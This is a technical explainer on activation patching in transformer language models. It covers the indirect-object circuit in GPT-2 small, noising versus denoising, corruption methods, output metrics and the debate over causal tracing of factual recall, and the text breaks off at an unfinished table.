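# Activation patching and the linear representation hypothesis: locating the components that cause a language model's behaviour

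## Model components, directions and what it means to be causally important

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It computes them with millions or billions of arithmetic operations, and training leaves no record of what any of these operations is for. Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of the network cause a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the model on one text and saves the numbers that one part produces. She then runs the model on a second text, replaces that part's numbers with the saved ones, and measures how much the prediction changes.

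Researchers often combine activation patching with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model encodes a concept, such as the truth of a statement, as a direction in the space of its activations. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher can attribute behaviour to one direction within a component instead of to the whole component, though this more specific claim is harder to check.

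### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, but the stream itself does no processing.

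Each layer has two kinds of part. Attention heads move information between positions. For every token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, then copies over a linear function of whatever stands at the heavily weighted positions. (Researchers say that the head "attends to" those positions.) The other part is the MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron, which works on one position at a time and passes its input through a nonlinear function. Its individual units are neurons. If h(l) is the residual stream at some position after layer l, a(l) the combined output of that layer's heads and m(l) the output of its MLP, then

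h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

The final residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP layer. We can therefore divide the model into components, which are parts whose output a researcher can replace individually. An activation is the vector that a component outputs, or that the residual stream holds, at one layer and token position during a run.

At the last position, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The gap between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, so researchers often measure a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

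### The running example: indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, whose name occurs twice. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

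A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and identified 26 of the model's 144 heads that together carry out something close to this rule.

| Group | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position just after it |
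| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last token, pick up that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
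| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | A mixed group, several of which copy the name when the name movers are out of action |

Two of the induction heads and one of the duplicate token heads have blurry attention patterns, and their membership is less certain than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues also looked only for heads. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little damage, but knocking out all of them together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads do not produce the behaviour alone. Even so, few behaviours in a real language model have been studied so closely, and researchers keep returning to this one to test new methods. Researchers refer to heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

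### Directions and projections

A direction is a vector u of length one. The projection of an activation h on u is the dot product u·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. With h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times u from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose projection on u is zero. A researcher can set the projection to any other value by adding or subtracting a different multiple of u, which leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

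Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Single coordinates of the stream therefore have no special status, which is a reason to think in directions instead.

The unembedding supplies a direction whose role is known. Each name has an unembedding vector w, and its logit is w·h, where h is the final residual stream, so the logit difference is (w_Mary − w_John)·h. Since h is a sum of component outputs, the logit difference is also a sum with one term per component, though only approximately, because a normalisation step rescales h just before the unembedding. Wang and colleagues found that the more a name mover attends to a name, the further its output extends along that name's vector, with a correlation above 0.81. These terms capture only a component's direct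 effect on the output. An S-inhibition head acts indirectly, by changing where the name movers attend, so its output need not point towards either name.

### Information that is present but not used

For most concepts, researchers can't read a direction directly from a weight matrix and have to look for one. They usually train a probe, a small and often linear classifier, to predict a property from an activation. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the property is decodable from that activation, but the model may not rely on it.

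A probe can detect a direction that has no effect on the model's output. Later components read the residual stream through matrices, and if a component's matrix sends a direction to zero, that component cannot respond to it, however easily a probe detects it. Activations also carry much information that the model's task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes recovered tense from one of these models with 82.2% accuracy, against 82.4% for a counterpart trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. With random initial embeddings, accuracy on this type of model fell to about 60%.

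To learn whether a model uses a property, one has to change that property inside the model and observe the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a Google model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Before the deletion, a probe could identify whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. BERT's word prediction accuracy stayed at 94% after that information was deleted. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than five points. In these tests they intervened on the last representation before the output, and they suggest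 that the model may process phrase boundaries earlier.

Later experiments found the same gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses, though it was not always as clear. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets. Nesting depth was decodable, but deleting the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. Further interventions suggested that the decodable directions help determine where the head attends, so it would be too strong to call them unused.

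In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Some features had both a large weight in the probe and a strong influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Deleting these flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. On statements that were not used to select the features, the gap was much narrower, with 12% of answers flipped by deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model, and 8.5% by deleting those that mattered only to the probe.

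The mismatch between what can be decoded and what has a causal effect also varies from model to model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) linearly decoded relations between concepts and their parent categories in all four models it tested, but the directions it found in Qwen3 14B only weakly affected the words the model predicted. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Swapping certain middle-layer activations changed the model's count even though probes recovered little about the count from them, so a failed probe doesn't prove that an activation has no causal effect.

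### Where patching comes from

The idea of intervening on an intermediate step is older than language models. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) considers a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that runs through aspirin, one would withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken while on it. Pearl calls the resulting change the natural indirect effect. It can rarely be measured in patients, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. Measuring it in a neural network is easy, because one can run the same model on both inputs and record its intermediate values.

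*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) treats neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin in the earlier example. In the paper's worked example, the model gives "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she" after "The nurse said that". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. A neuron's indirect effect is the change in this ratio when the prompt still contains "nurse" but the neuron is set to the value it takes for "man".

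Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used interventions to test whether BERT followed a particular algorithm for reasoning about negation. Their technique, which later work calls the interchange intervention, replaces an internal vector from one input with the corresponding vector from another and checks whether the output changes as it would if the model followed the algorithm. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In one example, they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model would probably no longer answer "Seattle", then restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the results suggested that MLP layers in the middle of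 the network were important at the last token of the subject's name.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list all of these as names for activation patching and add resample ablation. The operation is nearly the same in each case, but the source of the replacement numbers and the run that receives them vary, and the terminology can obscure these differences. Pearl's natural indirect effect measures the result of changing the intermediate step while everything else stays at its baseline. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows another convention in causal statistics and uses the same term for the opposite experiment, in which everything else stays in the treated state.

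### Three meanings of "important"

What activation patching tests depends on which run receives the copied activation. The clean run uses a prompt that elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted run uses a version altered so that it does not. Noising copies a component's corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is needed for the behaviour. Denoising copies its clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

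Suppose a behaviour scores 1 when present and 0 when absent, and depends on two components, A and B. If it requires both, noising A removes the behaviour, an effect of 1, while denoising A has an effect of 0 because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough, noising A has an effect of 0 and denoising A restores the behaviour, an effect of 1. The interaction effect is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, so it is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. It measures how much A's contribution depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the third sense of "important", a component contributes to the behaviour given that state.

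Real heads show the same patterns. Vaidyanathan and colleagues re-measured the indirect object heads on 1,000 prompt pairs. Denoising name mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest effect. The interaction was −2.28. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 of the 144 heads by noising, but only one did by denoising, at rank 19. The signal these heads send about the repeated name has little effect unless the later heads are also in their clean state. Either experiment alone would have missed heads that rank near the top in the other.

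All three meanings also depend on the set of prompts, because patching can detect only components that respond to the difference between the clean and corrupted versions. In the measurements above, the corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, so no name was repeated, and induction head 5.5 ranked second under noising. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used corrupted prompts that only swapped the two names, both versions contained a repeated name, and none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising.

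## Setting up an activation patching experiment

An activation patching experiment needs two prompts and three runs of the model. Suppose a researcher wants to know which components recall where a landmark is. Her clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". Her corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the three runs:

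1. Run the clean prompt and cache (save) the activations of the components under study.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one activation with its cached clean value, let the later layers compute as usual, and record the output.

If the model favours "Paris" more in the third run than in the second, the patched-in activation carries information that the model uses to get from the landmark to the city. The researcher repeats the third run for each layer, position or head of interest and records a score for each. This procedure is called denoising. Noising swaps the roles of the first two runs, and it can give the same component a different score.

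GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, so patching each head at each position separately takes 2,016 runs for one pair of prompts. Patching each head at all positions at once takes 144.

Activation patching requires overwriting a model's activations, which an interface that returns only text doesn't allow. Outside researchers therefore mostly work with models whose weights they can download. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gives this as a reason for studying Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

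The model also has to show the behaviour on the clean prompt. When Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they used only facts that the model completed correctly. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. This is difficult with models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the reasoning changes the token positions. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how a model weighs early rewards against later ones in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, and chose Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 partly because it answers without such reasoning. When the lengths differ, a researcher can patch only the positions that correspond. Rana compared a question with the same question plus an order not to use the obvious answer, and patched only the position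 where the answer begins.

Coding errors can produce effects that look like findings. One way to test for them is to run a patch that overwrites nothing, which should reproduce the original output exactly. In the first version of Rana's paper, patched runs reused a cached state that earlier patches had altered. After fixing this and several other mistakes, Rana ran the check on the corrected code and reran every experiment.

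### From coarse to fine

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the residual stream first, then smaller components. A patch to the stream replaces everything the model has computed at that position so far. In GPT-2 small, a sweep over 12 layers and 14 positions takes 168 runs per prompt pair. The sweep shows roughly where the relevant information is at each depth, and the researcher can then patch attention outputs, MLP outputs, single heads or neurons in those places.

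Two corners of this map are uninformative. Patching the altered tokens just after the embedding turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, and patching the last position after the final layer copies the clean prediction. The researcher wants to know how the information travels between these corners. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), the prompts in each pair had equal length and differed only in the user request, which called for a different tool in each prompt. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the early effects came from the positions where the requests differed. The largest later effect came from attention at the last token of the prompt, in layer 23.

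Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, worked from coarse to fine to find where models hold the rhyme for the second line of a couplet. If the first line ends in "fright", the second should end in a word like "night". They copied the residual stream from a prompt with a different rhyme into the clean run, at either the rhyme word or the line break, and counted how often the new line rhymed with the other prompt's word. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word worked in the early layers and lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth and peaked at a 63% success rate in layer 33. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, although linear probes could decode the rhyme at the line break.

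They then patched individual heads at Gemma's line break. No single head in layers 27 to 45 had a measurable effect, but patching together the five heads that attended most to the rhyme word raised the rate to 46%. A researcher who had started with single heads would probably have concluded that the line break was irrelevant. These numbers come from only five prompt pairs, whose individual rates in layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90%.

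A coarse sweep can also mislead if it covers only one position. When Rana copied the residual stream at one position from the prompt without the prohibition into the run with it, patches in layers 0 to 17 changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. The early layers may still represent the prohibition, since later layers can get that information from other positions. On prompts where the model had originally avoided the forbidden word, patching layer 26 raised the word's probability by 0.24. On prompts where the model had used it, patching layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, which suggests that naming the word in the prohibition had made the model more likely to use it. The largest change, a rise of 0.38, came from patching layer 27, but this is the model's last layer, so the patch just copied the other prompt's prediction.

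*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) compares patching at several sets of token positions. The experiments place a learned prefix before a syllogism so that the model changes its verdict, then copy activations at one late layer from the run without the prefix into the run with it. Patching all the prompt tokens removed 74% to 82% of the prefix's effect in Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3-8B and a Qwen3.6 model. Patching the answer token alone removed 43% in Qwen3-8B but only 1% and 5% in the other two. Patching the tokens of the syllogism removed none of the effect in any model.

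### What a prompt pair can reveal

Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so it can miss others that the model depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that represent the fact that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

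The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines which components the researcher can find. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre tests for components that process the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian tests for components that track the language. Comparing prompts ending in "in the city of" and "in the country of" tests for components that select which fact about the landmark to recall.

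The indirect object sentence allows finer distinctions. In the clean version, the names are "Mary and John … John" and the answer is "Mary". The variants below are based on those of Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Corrupted names | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Bob | The names, but not the pattern of repetition | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now "John", still the first name in the sentence | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position |
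| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now "John", the second name | Both the identity and the position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name occurs twice | Components that respond to a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and no name occurs twice | Nearly everything involved in the task |

Another variant, "John and Mary … John", moves the indirect object without changing the answer. The clean and corrupted outputs are almost the same, so there is almost no difference for a patch to restore.

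Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of corrupted prompt matters for GPT-2 small. They patched each head in turn over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across heads. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and measured the effect by logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5, both negative name movers and one of the three name movers. When they instead kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, they detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no S-inhibition heads.

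Different heads stand out because the two kinds of corruption remove different information. The first leaves both names in the sentence, so patching only has to restore the signal about which one is repeated, which the S-inhibition heads pass on. The second removes "Mary" from the prompt. Restoring the signal about the repeated name then helps little because the correct name isn't there to copy, so the heads that stand out are those that write the name to the output.

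*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) examines how Llama2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, assembles a word from fragments. Busigin and Pinter took words that the model normally reads as one token, split each into two, and compared the model's late-layer activation for the split word with its activation for the whole word. Some splits worked well ("po" + "or") and others badly ("err" + "or"). To separate the work of attention from that of the MLP, they copied one component's output from a successful run into a failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word.

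In pairs that shared the second fragment, such as "poor" and "error", patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap. In pairs that shared the first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", the same patch closed 1%, while patching the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention at the second fragment brings in information from the first, so when the first fragments are the same, its output is nearly the same too. Someone who tested only pairs that shared the first fragment might have concluded that attention plays no part in assembling words. Busigin and Pinter found the same difference between attention and MLP outputs in all twelve models they tested, though the number of layers involved varied.

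*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same idea to multiple-choice questions, with one corrupted prompt that swaps the answer's symbol and another that swaps its content. Heimersheim and Nanda advise making narrow changes while exploring, so that each result has few possible explanations. To confirm an account of a whole mechanism, they suggest using prompts that vary everything the account covers.

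### Ways to corrupt the model

The examples so far all use a second prompt as the corrupted input, usually the clean prompt with a few words replaced by similar ones. Without a second prompt, a researcher can add random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, or run the clean prompt and overwrite a component's output with zeros or with its average value.

| Method | Replacement | Advantage | Risk |
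|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Activations from a matched prompt with different key words | Both runs use ordinary text and differ in a known way | Needs words of equal token length and detects only what differs |
| Gaussian noise | Clean activations, restored in a run whose key embeddings carry random noise | Needs no matched prompt | The noise may disrupt components that have nothing to do with the missing information |
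| Zero ablation | Zeros | Needs no reference data | Zero may be far from anything the component normally outputs |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a set of prompts | Keeps the component's typical output | Depends on the set, and the average may match no real input |

The noise has to be strong enough to make the corrupted run differ from the clean one. Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. At one standard deviation, the two runs hardly differed, so there was little effect to trace.

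Noise this strong may do more than remove information. Zhang and Nanda found that on clean prompts, the name movers in GPT-2 small put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Token replacement reversed the two names' roles but otherwise left the attention pattern the same. Adding noise to the second "John" split the heads' attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with all of it under token replacement. When the effect was measured in probability, noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although this duplicate token head normally helps with the task.

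Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. All the heads they detected with either method were among the 26 already known, and they detected one of these, duplicate token head 3.0, only with noise. In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" with a later year. On this task, the results with noise were much less orderly, and the two methods detected largely different heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever suitable words exist, and noise otherwise.

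To compare zero and mean ablation, we can follow *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) and write a component's output as μ + δ(x), where μ is its average over reference prompts and δ(x) is the part that depends on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, so a component can seem important because later layers depend on μ, even if μ carries no information about the prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), but it can also produce unnatural activations. If a head outputs +1 and −1 equally often, its mean is 0, a value that later layers never otherwise receive from it.

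Mean ablation isn't always better than zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* studies which heads reasoning models need for benchmark questions, and the versions of mean ablation it tried gave nearly the same results for different groups of heads. The paper therefore uses zero ablation and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output.

The choice of replacement activations can change an experiment's conclusions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a behaviour, has an advantage on the range of inputs it was extracted from. When the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, the advantage was small but statistically significant in every model. With mean ablation, it was not significant in any model. With zero ablation, it disappeared, but zero ablation also reduced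 the larger models' accuracy to almost zero.

Effect sizes are also hard to compare across methods. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the activations of the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with zeros, with averages, and with activations from a prompt that has a different answer. The third method reduced accuracy the most. It pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, while the other two mainly remove information.

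### Measuring the output

A raw change in logit difference is difficult to compare between prompts, because some prompts start with a larger gap than others. Researchers therefore often divide it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. With LD for the logit difference,

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.0 in the clean run and −3.0 in the corrupted run, and that restoring one head brings the corrupted run to 0.6. The recovery is (0.6 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.6, so the patch closed 60% of the gap between the two runs. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean value. The score can fall below 0 if the patch pushes the model further from the right answer, and it can also rise above 1. For noising, the corresponding score measures how far the patch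 moves the clean run towards the corrupted value, as a share of the same gap, (LD_clean − LD_patched) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

The division becomes unreliable when the denominator is small. Zhang and Nanda saw this with a different measure, taken from earlier work on arithmetic. One of its terms divides the gain in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. Under token replacement, the probability in the corrupted run is often tiny, and dividing by it made one group of layers look far more important than the rest.

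Many studies use the probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference. Probability is easy to understand, but components add to logits, and the same addition can change the probability by very different amounts depending on where the probability starts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising a logit by 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

Measuring probability can also miss components that harm performance. Restoring such a component in the corrupted run should make the right answer less likely, but a probability can't fall below zero. After Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could score lower than −0.03. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, which didn't reach their detection threshold of −0.027, although the logit difference identified it clearly. When they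 corrupted the prompt with noise instead, the original answer kept a probability of 0.13, so it could fall further, and both negative name movers passed the threshold. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the probability was 0.0005, so neither head could be detected this way.

Another advantage of the logit difference is that it doesn't change when a head raises the logits of all names equally, so such a head doesn't show up as part of the mechanism that chooses between "Mary" and "John".

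The logit difference can rise even when a patch restores nothing. In the example above, the patch raised it by 3.6, but the logit of "Mary" may have gone up by 3.6 or that of "John" may have gone down by the same amount. The corrupted run usually puts a high probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that simply damages the model will tend to make that answer less likely, which raises the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately.

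A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary. If P_clean(t) is the probability of token t in the clean run and P(t) its probability in another run, then

D(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ P_clean(t) · log[P_clean(t) / P(t)],

where the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. The effect of a patch is the divergence of the corrupted run minus that of the patched run, so a positive score means that the patch brought the predictions closer to the clean ones. The researcher doesn't need to choose a wrong answer for comparison, and Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name movers with this measure. But it also counts changes that have nothing to do with the task, including those from a head that raises all names.

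Accuracy and other all-or-nothing measures are less suitable for exploration. If ten components each contribute a little, removing any one of them may leave the top answer unchanged, or one may seem solely responsible because its small effect happened to be enough to change the answer. This may partly explain why Ma and Rui found almost no effect for one, two or three heads and then a rate of 46% for five, since counting rhymes is a poor way to detect small shifts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, which takes little extra work once the runs are done, and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree.

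### Causal tracing and the disputed factual recall peak

The choice of corruption and measure strongly affected one of the best-known results in the field, which Meng and colleagues obtained by causal tracing. Over their 1,000 facts, adding noise to the subject's name reduced the average probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, in layer 15 alone, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points.

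"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested whether attention or the MLPs were responsible for recalling a fact. Restoring a single layer's attention or MLP output generally had a negligible effect, so the paper reports the effect of restoring a window of ten adjacent layers. At the last subject token, the best window of MLP layers raised the probability of the correct answer by 6.6 percentage points, and the best window of attention layers raised it by 1.6. Each window's effect is plotted at its middle layer, so the MLP peak at layer 17 came from patching layers 13 to 22.

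Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream at one layer while holding the MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, whereas holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values made no comparable difference. They took this to confirm that the middle MLP layers are essential for recalling the fact.

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment with both noise and token replacement. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in each pair had the same length but different answers. With windows of five layers, they found the familiar peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when they used noise, but it was hardly visible when they used token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher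 with noise, and the gap appeared whether they measured probability or the logit difference.

Noise does not always produce a sharper peak than token replacement. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on addition and subtraction problems, token replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda explicitly do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

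The output measure also affected how important the last subject token appeared. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers at that token and divided the total by the total for the tokens in the middle of the subject's name. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 when they measured probability and 0.77 when they measured the logit difference. With token replacement, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22.

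Restoring several layers at once, as a window, also raised the peak. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a whole window with the sum of the effects of restoring each of its layers alone. In the original set-up, which corrupts with noise and measures probability, the peak for the whole window was 1.40 times as high as the peak for the sum with three layers, 1.75 times with five and 1.59 times with ten. They suggest two reasons. Restoring every layer in a window stops corrupted information from passing through any of them, and several layers may together do something that none can do alone. If the second reason is right, the extra effect is real but belongs to the group of layers, not to the layer at its centre. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

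These results undermine the claim that the effect peaks sharply at one place, because that peak depends on corrupting the prompt with noise, patching a window of layers together and, to some extent, using probability as the metric. The middle MLP layers could still be important for recalling facts.

Later work has also questioned whether the peak occurs in the MLPs in every model. An early sign came from GPT-J, where *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a strong effect in the earliest attention layers at the last subject token. Holding MLP or attention outputs at their corrupted values again pointed to the MLPs, so the paper concludes that attention probably recognises the name and the MLPs recall the fact. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. The GPT and Llama models mostly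 showed the original pattern of early MLP layers. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, restoring the early attention layers also had a large effect, and in some of these models it was larger than the effect of restoring the MLPs.

Choe and colleagues ran two follow-up tests, which gave conflicting results. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, holding the most influential attention layers at their corrupted values reduced the restoration effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLP layers. But when they set the attention outputs of five consecutive early layers to zero, the model's top predictions contained far fewer words related to the subject. They trust the second test more, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. However, setting activations to zero also has problems, and their tracing still relied on Gaussian noise and probability. It remains unknown whether the attention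 peak in Qwen would also appear with token replacement.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the original procedure on Gemma-2-2B, using windows of ten layers even though the model has only 26. The gap between the effects of blocking MLP and attention outputs was largest in layers 3 to 10, and the paper uses this result to choose which layers to edit to change a stored fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines whether tracing is a good guide for such edits.

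## Reading the score of a single component

A sweep over a model's heads gives each head a score, which measures the effect of changing that head alone while the model processes the clean prompt (noising) or the corrupted prompt (denoising). This is narrower than the head's share of the behaviour. A researcher who has run only one of the two experiments should be careful about judging a head's importance, especially about calling it unimportant.

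### What noising and denoising miss

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a small circuit inside a larger network. Components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. A and B are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one.

If component C needs both A and B (an AND circuit), noising finds all three, but denoising finds only C, because restoring A or B alone leaves the other off. If C needs just one of the two (an OR circuit), denoising finds all three, but noising finds only C, because disabling A or B alone leaves the other on.

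In real transformers, AND circuits arise where one component depends on another, such as when a later head uses an earlier head's output. OR circuits arise where components work in parallel and can replace each other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the ADDER gate, which sums its inputs' contributions. It proves that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates.

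Denoising also favours late components. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a hypothetical model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising detects both word embeddings, the head and the neuron, while denoising detects only the neuron. The model computed the neuron's clean value from the clean embeddings and the head's clean output, so copying that value into the corrupted run also carries over their effect. A high denoising score therefore doesn't show that a component is independent of earlier ones.

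### The interaction effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the gap between noising and denoising in a way that applies to any component, not just to logic gates. Let Y be the output measure, such as the logit difference. For each component, they compare four runs: the clean run, the corrupted run, the corrupted run with the component denoised, and the clean run with the component noised. Three quantities follow:

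- The pure indirect effect is what denoising measures: PIE = Y_denoised − Y_corrupted.
- The natural indirect effect is what noising measures: NIE = Y_clean − Y_noised.
- The interaction effect is the difference between them: INT = NIE − PIE = Y_clean − Y_noised − Y_denoised + Y_corrupted.

The table gives these quantities for component A in the two circuits above and in a third circuit where A and B each contribute half of the output.

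| Circuit | Clean | Corrupted | A denoised | A noised | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
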